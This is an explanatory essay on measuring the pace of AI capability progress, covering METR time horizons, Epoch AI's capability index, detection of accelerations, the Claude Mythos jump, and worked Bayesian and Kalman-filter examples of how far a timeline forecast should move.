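In November 2026, METR released new estimates that cover much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Results were much weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

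Ordinary benchmark percentages can hide differences in capability near 0% and 100%. When OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. No later model can improve much on those scores, however capable it is. Two models that both score 0% on a very hard test may also differ enormously in capability.

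Even between the minimum and maximum scores, the same number of percentage points can represent very different gains. If scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, the same increase in ability could take one model from 50% to 72%, another from 95% to 98%, and a third from 1% to 2.5%. Measured in percentage points, the first model would seem to have improved about 15 times as much as the third. Mistakes in the answer key distort the top of the scale further, because a model that answers every question correctly then scores below 100%.

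### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The ECI uses that S-shaped curve to put many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

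Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models can be compared even if one was tested only on easy benchmarks and the other only on hard ones, as long as other models were tested on both kinds. The index can therefore continue after individual benchmarks saturate, provided that new, harder ones are released in time and enough models are tested on them. The scale is least certain for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

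The scale has no natural zero or unit. The paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero, and the published index rescales the results again. Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful, and a rise from 150 points to 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable. New data can also change the scores of old models, so a forecaster measuring a year's gain should take both scores from the same edition of the index.

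On the paper's own scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the first GPT-4 scored 1.60. A straight line relating capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons explains 85% of the variation. On that line, a year's gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long, or a doubling roughly every four months. This agreement is some evidence that neither scale depends entirely on its own set of tests. But both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so both could miss a lack of progress on other kinds of tasks.

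A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicts, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A year in which AI companies concentrated on coding could look fast or slow depending on how many coding benchmarks the index includes. Splitting one benchmark in two would double its influence. Time horizons also vary between fields, and Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

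A high index score may also be weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The gain in each year

To turn horizons into a yearly gain, take the best model available at the end of each year and count the doublings:

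**gain = log₂(horizon at the end of the year / horizon at the start)**

The table below does this with METR's estimates from both versions of its tasks. The last column subtracts Ho and colleagues' scores for notable models, which start in 2023.

| Year | Best horizon at year's end (version 1.1) | Gain, version 1.1 | Gain, original tasks | Gain, Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 minutes | 2.7 doublings | 3.8 doublings | – |
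| 2024 | 38 minutes | 3.2 doublings | 2.3 doublings | 0.68 |
| 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 3.4 doublings | 2.8 doublings | 0.37 by August |
| 2026 | At least 16 h (April) | At least 1.3 doublings by April | – | – |

Both figures for 2023 start from GPT-3.5's 36-second horizon on the original tasks, because METR never tested that model on the new ones.

The fastest of the three full years had about a quarter more doublings than the slowest on version 1.1, and about two-thirds more on the original tasks. 2023 was the slowest year on version 1.1 but the fastest on the original tasks. On Ho and colleagues' scale, 2024 looks faster than 2025, based on GPT-5's gain over eight months, which works out to about 0.55 a year. Each year's gain could plausibly be off by a doubling or more, so these figures can't establish that any of the three years was unusually fast.

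Progress in the last part of 2026 is harder to measure because the tasks changed. Going from 6 hours 34 minutes on the old tasks to a 40-hour working week on the new ones by the time of GPT-6 Astra would be a gain of 2.6 doublings, but some of that gain could come from the change of tasks. Comparing only models that METR has measured on the same tasks would avoid this problem.

### Release dates and records

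Calendar years can distort the figures because the horizon jumps when a company releases a better model. The 38-minute horizon at the end of 2024 belongs to OpenAI's o1, which came out that December. If it had come out a few weeks later, in January, the best model at the end of 2024 would have been a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 20 minutes. The measured gain would have fallen from 3.2 doublings to 2.3 for 2024 and risen from 3.4 to 4.3 for 2025.

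The table's figure for 2024 also covers more than a year of progress. At the start of 2024, the record on METR's tasks was still essentially GPT-4's, from March 2023, so the rise from there to o1 took 21 months. That is one doubling every six and a half months, rather than every 3.7 months as the calendar-year figure implies. Fitting a line through the release dates of several models avoids both problems. A forecaster who wants only a yearly figure should at least divide the gain by the actual time between the two models. Companies also vary in how long they test models before release, so release dates show only roughly when they achieved a capability.

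Many charts count only the models that set records, which also distorts measured progress. Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, for example, plots the highest of METR's estimates so far. A model is more likely to set a record if measurement error raises its estimate. Suppose several models are equally capable and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of three estimates will be about 0.4 doublings too high on average, and the highest of ten nearly 0.8. If METR tests more models each year, the record can rise a little even without progress.

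Opus 4.6's record time horizon may overstate progress. METR put it at 12 hours, but GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which came out in the same month or the next, all had horizons between 5.7 and 6.5 hours. A forecaster who used the record would have put AI about one doubling, or four months, further ahead than one who used those three models. Gaps in testing can make progress look smaller. As of May 2026, METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so its chart omits any record they might have set.

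### Tuning and test conditions

A company can raise a benchmark score by training its models on similar problems, sometimes without meaning to. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original version of METR's benchmark had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons for much of 2025. METR had published the topic of each one. A model trained heavily on a few of those topics could gain a much longer horizon without improving as much at other work.

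It is hard to tell tuning from real improvement. Opus 4.6's horizon drops 40% when the public tasks are removed, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research problems that version 1.1 takes from the RE-Bench benchmark. Barry explains that a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 also seems to be unusually good at these in general.

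Scores also depend on the software that lets a model use tools and on how much computing power it may spend on each problem. METR measured GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks with two testing systems and got 9.2 minutes on one and 6.0 on the other, a difference of 0.6 doublings. The difference almost disappeared when METR repeated the comparison on the newer tasks.

The computing power used to run a model matters more for long-run comparisons. Reasoning models, which spread in late 2024, do better partly because they use more computation per answer. Some of the gain in those years therefore came from an increase that companies can't continue at the same rate without making each answer much more expensive. More recently, scores have sometimes understated the improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while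 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75. A forecaster who recorded only the scores would miss that the newer model took about half the time.

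## Telling a lasting change of pace from noise

When a capability index rises by 30 points in a year instead of the expected 15, as in the earlier example, the extra gain may be noise, a one-off jump or a lasting change of pace. Suppose the index started the year at 100.

All three explanations fit a reading of 130 at the end of the year, but they predict different readings afterwards:

| Explanation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
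|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 130 | 130 | 145 |
| One-off jump | 130 | 145 | 160 |
| Lasting change of pace | 130 | 160 | 190 |

If the fast year was noise, the next year will look like a standstill, because real progress will only raise the true level from 115 to the fast year's reading. A forecaster who took the fast year at face value could then make a second mistake and conclude that AI progress has stalled.

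Researchers can check for noise right away by testing the same models on different tasks. Telling a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace takes longer because the two predictions start from the same level. After three months they differ by less than 4 points, or three months of progress at the old pace, and a single score can easily be wrong by that much. After a year they differ by 15 points.

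A fast spell can also last a few years and then end. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and METR's time horizon will go back to doubling every seven months. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That lead equals about 3.4 doublings, or two years of progress at the slower pace. Forecasters who extrapolate the horizon should therefore keep their date two years earlier than it would have been without the fast spell, even after the pace returns to normal.

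### How often a detector gives a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect a real change of pace with their index. They simulated AI models whose true capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast. They generated noisy scores for these models on simulated benchmarks that got steadily harder. Then they estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, as they do with real models.

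One way to look for a change of pace is to fit two joined straight lines to the estimated capabilities of the best models, letting the fitting procedure choose where the lines meet. A change counts as detected if the later line is steeper than the earlier one by more than a set factor.

With a moderate amount of noise, a doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months. Larger accelerations hardly shortened the delay. Noise affected the delay far more. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

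This quick detection came with frequent false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, in combination with other evidence.

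Bayes' rule shows how little an alarm of this kind should change a forecast. Suppose the detector catches 95% of real accelerations, a figure that does not come from the paper. Dividing this by the 38% false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5. A forecaster who gave a lasting acceleration a 10% chance has prior odds of 1 to 9. The alarm raises the odds to 2.5 to 9, or a probability of 22%. In 100 such cases, the detector would flag 9 or 10 real accelerations and 34 false ones.

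The answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At 14%, the same alarm would raise the probability to 43%, and at 54% only to 16%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 5/62 that lowers the probability from 10% to about 1%. Running the detector again a month later adds little, because nearly all the data are the same.

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year on the paper's scale before the break and by 0.689 after it. This 1.95-fold increase is the best-supported acceleration in recent AI progress, and it fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set. METR's time horizon supports the finding, since its doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four during 2024, which would be a 1.75-fold increase in pace.

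The estimated date, April 2024, is less certain. It is several months before the release of the first reasoning models, which Ho and colleagues consider the likely cause of the faster progress. The method may have put the break too early because two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump. If capability jumped in the autumn and then grew faster, the closest fit could be a steeper line that starts in the spring.

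### Epoch AI's test on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked at the same question with more data and a method that allows for jumps. Its researchers used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices they built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, so both the level and the slope could change. The others included a line with a bend, an exponential curve, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

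A flexible curve can fit past data closely just by following the noise, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. The researchers used expanding-window cross-validation, in which they fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the later ones, and recorded the errors. They then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process until they ran out of data. They had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months.

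On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Both explanations in the table above can therefore be true of the same event, and a forecaster who asks only whether progress jumped or sped up may miss that it did both.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways to check that the result didn't depend on which models it counted. In one, it drew straight lines between successive records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

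The test was much less informative about the shape of the acceleration. Several of the curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been steady since, while an exponential curve or a hyperbola implies that it is still speeding up. The difference matters for a timeline forecast because curves that are nearly indistinguishable over six months can be very far apart after five years.

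WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. In this test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. AI companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML didn't speed up. Or progress may have sped up undetected, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

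The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. AI companies have also targeted both fields. The acceleration is direct evidence about when coding will be automated, but it should count for less in a forecast about AGI, which also has to do work that is hard to check.

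### How common are changes of pace?

How much an alarm should move a forecaster depends on how likely a change of pace was beforehand. Ryan Adams and David MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method that includes this prior probability. The forecaster chooses h, the chance that the pace changes in a given period, such as a quarter. If the pace changes about once every four years, h is 1/16 per quarter.

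The method then tracks the run length, the time since the last change. Nobody knows the true run length, so the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible one, depending on whether the current pace began this quarter, last quarter, or earlier. Each new quarter either extends the run, with probability 1 − h, or starts a new one, with probability h. The forecaster then raises the probability of the run lengths that predicted the new result well and lowers the others. In the full method, each run length has its own estimate of the pace, based only on data since that run began.

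For a single quarter and two possible paces, the calculation is Bayes' rule with h as the prior:

**odds of a change = h / (1 − h) × (chance of the result at the new pace / chance of the result at the old pace)**

Suppose the old pace is 15 index points a year and the only possible new pace is 30, or 7.5 a quarter. Each quarter's measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A measured gain of exactly 7.5 points in a quarter is about 2.2 times as likely at the new pace as at the old one. With h at 1/16, the odds of a change are then 1/15 × 2.2, a probability of 13%.

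If the fast quarters continue, the evidence accumulates. The table adds up the probabilities of all the quarters in which the change could have begun, assuming there was at most one:

| Quarters at 7.5 points | Changes every 10 years | Every 4 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 24% |
| 2 | 15% | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 71% |
| 4 | 51% | 73% | 85% |

After a full year of progress at exactly double the old pace, someone who expects a lasting change of pace every ten years should still give about even odds that one has happened, while someone who expects one every two years should be fairly confident that it has.

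History gives only a rough idea of which prior is right. Epoch AI's data on the ECI begin in March 2022 and show one clear change of pace in the following four years. That suggests a rate of about one every four years, but a single event is also consistent with a rate two or three times higher or lower.

This simple version has a serious weakness because it doesn't allow for a one-time jump. Suppose the index rises by 12 points in one quarter because of a single very large model, then by the usual 3.75 in each of the next two. If lasting changes are expected every four years, the probability of one rises to 49% after the jump, then falls to 32% and 20%. The forecaster would come close to declaring a lasting change, then spend months backing away from it. Including a jump as a separate possibility from the start, with its own prior, fixes this.

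### The jump at Claude Mythos

This problem came up in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model considerably larger than its predecessors. Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks. Until then, its best models' scores had risen in a nearly straight line. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated from Anthropic's chart that Mythos scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

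Anthropic's published estimates of how much its pace had increased depended strongly on when the change was assumed to have begun. If it began with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the pace had risen from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the pace had risen from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor rested on very little evidence, because only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos, and a new trend that starts just before a jump will have a steep slope.

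In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up with competitors. Second, the company might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train Mythos, which would make gains arrive sooner than they otherwise would have. Third, AI might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, so that progress on such tasks would keep accelerating. Fourth, AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger, and he thought AI was not helping researchers enough to produce such a leap.

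He also pointed out that Mythos seemed to be roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version of the index. A reader replied that this estimate came from the same Anthropic scores, converted to Epoch AI's scale for comparison with other companies' models. Mythos could therefore be well ahead of Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's. The industry's trend is the more relevant baseline for forecasting when any company will reach a milestone.

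Todd listed what to look for next, including whether the next one or two major releases would also be above trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos. This was weak evidence against a lasting change, because Opus 4.7 was a smaller model and Anthropic had had little time to use Mythos in developing it.

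The successor to Mythos Preview was a better test of whether the faster pace would last. In the July 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin described Mythos as six months of progress in three. But he said progress seemed to have returned to its earlier rate over the following two months, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos heavily in their research. He thought the model's size most likely explained the jump. He expected that companies would probably train a new largest-ever model every year or two, with a similar jump each time and the old pace in between.

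If Wiblin is right about such jumps, forecasters should include them in the long-run pace. An index that rises by 15 points a year and jumps by another 6 every two years rises by an average of 18 points a year. A forecaster who dismisses each jump as a one-off will repeatedly underestimate that pace. But the old trend may already include earlier jumps, in which case adding them would count them twice.

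Wiblin stressed that two data points two months apart couldn't settle the matter, and a rough calculation supports him. Over two months, Anthropic's index would rise by 2.6 points at the old pace of 15.5 points a year and by 4.8 points at the faster pace of 28.8. If the error in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 2 points, a result exactly on the old pace would be less than twice as likely after a one-time jump as after a lasting change. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should have lowered the probability of a lasting change from 50% to about 35%.

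Over a full year, the predictions are 13 points apart. Even if the error were twice as large, a result in line with the old pace would favour a jump by about 250 to 1.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November there was a year of data. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining internal figures on benchmark scores (including those for unreleased models), computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They also held about fifteen interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

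According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, in a single year.

This is very close to the factor of 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April by starting the new trend at Opus 4.5. That estimate used more models than the factor of 4.28, which did not hold up. Wiblin's July reading was reasonable given the data he had but turned out to be premature. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

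The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover all the uncertainty. When METR varied its choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean the pace had barely changed. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, and METR offered two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its trend may be a better guide to real progress.

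METR was more tentative about what caused the acceleration than about its estimate of the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Different causes may therefore start and sustain a change of pace.

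Outsiders can check the figure of 1.9 much more thoroughly than the conclusion that AI is the main cause. METR published the index scores behind the figure, but Anthropic redacted much of the rest, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hasn't seen the full report.

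### Could it still have been a jump?

Mowshowitz observes that a single step at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the data from the public models alone. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The jump also seems too small to explain all of the faster pace. Mythos was 5.8 points above the old trend. If Anthropic's pace rose from about 15 points a year to 29, it gained about 14 extra points over the year. The jump would explain only about two-fifths of those, assuming both figures use the same version of the scale.

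A jump combined with a smaller change of pace is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that this combination fit the data quite well. Progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before it in one version, and 1.69 times as fast in another that allowed ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting research. dprkay guesses that the pace has now roughly doubled, but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

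dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. They are probably different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of points on the chart suggests. With error bars this wide, dprkay still considers it possible that the apparent acceleration is noise.

Another objection is that Anthropic's pace did double, but this doesn't show that the industry as a whole doubled its pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still running when METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) separated the ECI trend by company. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, by about the same factor. If the whole industry had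 doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.

nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's change was simply the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. This would fit METR's view that factors other than AI's help played a part in late 2025, and its lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together. It conflicts with METR's judgment that AI's help now accounts for most of the acceleration, and the evidence for that judgment is largely in the redacted material.

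Anthropic's faster pace could last under either explanation, but the two imply different forecasts for the industry. If Anthropic caught up by adopting a method that OpenAI already used, its doubling is weak evidence of how fast the industry's best models will improve, because the industry's trend has included that method since 2024. If AI is speeding up research, other companies can expect a similar change, and the industry's pace should rise too.

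Another year of Anthropic's scores would settle some of these disagreements. With an old pace of about 15 points a year, the competing accounts of 2026 predict roughly the following gains for the next twelve months:

| Account of 2026 | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| Noise inflated the latest scores | Under 15 points |
| A jump at Mythos, with no change of pace | 15 points |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 25 points |
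| A lasting change to 1.9 times the old pace | 29 points |

If the error in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 4 points, a gain of 29 points would favour a lasting change over a simple jump by several hundred to one. It would favour the full lasting change over a jump combined with a smaller lasting change by less than two to one.

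## Calculating how far the forecast should move

A forecaster who thinks a fast year was partly luck and partly a real change of pace has to turn that judgment into a date. The calculation takes only a few lines, but choosing the numbers is harder. Working through an example helps show how the date depends on them.

The example is an illustration, and its figures are nobody's actual forecast. At the start of the year, the best AI has a time horizon of 1.5 hours, about what METR's original tasks gave OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The milestone is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents affect the software business, uses as a skilled person's working year. The distance is:

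**log₂(2,000 / 1.5) = 10.38 doublings**

The forecaster expects the time horizon to double every seven months, or 1.71 times a year. That was the average rate from 2019 to 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the time horizon. At this pace, the milestone is 6.06 years away. The horizon then doubles three times during the year, reaching 12 hours.

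### The weight on the new year

Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the old pace has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year, so they saw about a two-thirds chance that the true pace was between 1.2 and 2.2. Progress also varies by chance from year to year. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.7.

Squaring the standard deviations gives the variances, 0.25 and 0.49. The weight on the new year, K, is:

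**K = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.49) = 0.34**

The forecaster moves their estimate of the pace by that fraction of the surprise:

**new pace = 1.71 + 0.34 × (3 − 1.71) = 2.15 doublings a year**

This is Bayes' rule for the case where both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The forecaster has two estimates of the pace, 1.71 from before and 3 from the new year, and weights each by one divided by its variance, which is 4 for the old estimate and about 2 for the new one. The old estimate therefore counts as much as about two years of data, so the new year gets about a third of the total weight.

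Someone surer of the old pace would give the year less weight. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time on its original tasks ran from 162 to 223 days, or 1.6 to 2.3 doublings a year, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 doublings a year. With that figure, K falls to 0.05. But the interval measures uncertainty about the past trend and leaves out the chance that the future pace will be different, so a forecaster should usually be less certain than it implies.

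### From the pace to the date

After the fast year, 7.38 doublings remain. At 2.15 doublings a year, they take 3.43 years, so the milestone arrives 4.43 years after the start of that year instead of 6.06. The forecast date therefore moves 1.6 years earlier.

About 0.75 years of that shift comes from the shorter distance left, because the year brought 1.29 more doublings than expected, which would have taken nine months at the old pace. The other 0.87 years come from the higher pace over the remaining distance.

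The answer depends heavily on how much of the surprise the forecaster puts down to chance:

| Treatment of the fast year | Weight on the year | New pace | Date moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky year that says nothing about the pace | 0 | 1.71 | 0.75 years |
| Yearly noise of 0.7 | 0.34 | 2.15 | 1.6 years |
| Yearly noise of 0.3 | 0.74 | 2.66 | 2.3 years |
| Adopt the year's pace outright | 1 | 3.00 | 2.6 years |

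If the three doublings are real, even someone who thinks the year was pure luck should move the date by nine months. A forecaster who accepts the other assumptions can't justify moving it by more than 2.6 years unless they expect the pace to keep rising.

### An equally bad year moves the date further

Suppose the year had fallen short by the same 1.29 doublings and brought only 0.43. The estimated pace would drop to 1.28 doublings a year, with 9.95 doublings still to go. The milestone would then arrive after 8.78 years, counting that year, which is 2.7 years later than originally forecast.

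The distance again accounts for 0.75 years of the difference. The rest comes from dividing the distance by the pace, because lowering the pace from 1.71 to 1.28 lengthens the wait by much more than raising it to 2.15 shortens it.

| | Before the year | After 3 doublings | After 0.43 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated pace | 1.71 | 2.15 | 1.28 |
| Doublings left | 10.38 | 7.38 | 9.95 |
| Median arrival, in years from the start | 6.1 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
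| 80% range | 4.4 to 9.7 | 3.8 to 5.5 | 6.5 to 14.1 |

The ranges include only the uncertainty about the pace. The standard deviation of the pace falls from 0.5 to 0.41 after either year, but the range of dates still widens after the slow year.

The forecaster thought the two results equally likely, and the resulting medians average 6.6 years, not 6.1. This is consistent because the conservation rule doesn't have to hold for medians. Someone who moves a date 1.6 years earlier after a good year should therefore have been prepared to move it more than 1.6 years later after an equally bad one.

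### Repeating the calculation every year

The next year, the forecaster can apply the same rule again, starting from the new estimate of 2.15 and its smaller uncertainty. Engineers call this procedure a Kalman filter and use it to track aircraft and spacecraft from noisy readings. At each step, the filter predicts the next reading, compares it with the real one, and corrects the estimate by a fraction K of the difference. It doesn't need the older readings, because the current estimate already reflects them.

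How K changes over time depends on whether the true pace can change. If the pace is fixed, evidence accumulates, so each new year matters less than the one before. With the example's numbers, K is about 1/(n + 2) in the nth year.

If the pace drifts, old data gradually become out of date. If it changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, the forecaster adds 0.09 to the variance of their estimate before each new year. Each year's data soon reduce the variance by about as much as drift adds, and K settles near 0.35.

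| Year | K if the pace is fixed | K if it drifts by 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

In the long run, a forecaster who expects this much drift gives 35% of the weight to the latest year, 23% to the one before, 15% to the one before that, and so on.

The order of the years also matters if the pace drifts, but not if it is fixed. Suppose a year of 3 doublings is followed by one of 0.43, for a total equal to what the forecaster originally expected over two years. With a fixed pace, the estimate returns to 1.71 doublings a year and the arrival date to 6.06 years. With drift, the slow year counts for more because it is more recent, so the estimated pace ends at 1.56 and the arrival date is about five months later than at the outset.

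In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looks back at a forecast that turned out too cautious and writes that it would probably have been better to predict the next year from the previous year alone than from the previous seven. That amounts to a much higher weight, with K set at 1. With yearly noise of 0.7, even a weight of 0.74 requires the pace to drift by a full doubling a year.

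But a drift of 0.3 may well be too small. If the doubling time shortened from seven months to four during 2024, the pace rose by 1.29 doublings a year. That is more than four standard deviations, and under the drift model a rise that large would happen about once in 100,000 years. Ordinary drift would be just as poor an explanation for METR's finding that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year. A forecaster who expects long stable periods with occasional large changes needs a different calculation.

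### Choosing between two trends

Suppose the forecaster thinks the time horizon doubles either every seven months or every four, with nothing in between. The first rate gives 1.71 doublings a year and the second gives 3. The horizon then doubles exactly 3 times in the year, and the yearly noise is still 0.7 doublings.

The result matches the faster trend's prediction and is 1.286 doublings above the slower one's. For a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is:

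**e^((1.286 / 0.7)² / 2) = 5.4**

A forecaster who gave each trend a 50% chance should now give the faster one 84%. One who gave it 10% should now give it 38%. The table also shows the effect on the average arrival date, in years from the start of the year:

| Chance of the faster trend before | Chance after | Average arrival before | Average arrival after | Moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
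| 10% | 38% | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 years |
| 25% | 64% | 5.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 84% | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 year |
| 90% | 98% | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 years |

The person who was nearly sure of the faster trend hardly changes their forecast, because the year went as they expected. The sceptic makes one of the larger revisions but still thinks the slower trend is more likely.

The prior matters a lot here, and the past data don't settle what it should be. In a forum comment, Korenblit compared a single straight trend with one that bends in early 2024. A method that weights models by how well they predict gave the bent trend 64% of the weight. But the two trends fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

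### Why the average of two trends can mislead

If the two trends are equally likely, the average pace is 2.36 doublings a year, which matches neither trend. The faster trend implies arrival in 3.5 years and the slower one in 6.1, so the average is 4.8. The forecast has two peaks, one near each trend's date, with a dip between them. Allowing for yearly noise, arrival near the average date is about half as likely as arrival near the slower trend's date, and about a quarter as likely as arrival near the faster trend's.

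A year with 2.36 doublings is equally probable under both trends, so it should leave the odds at 50-50. A forecaster who had merged the trends into a single expected pace of 2.36 doublings a year would instead take that result as confirmation.

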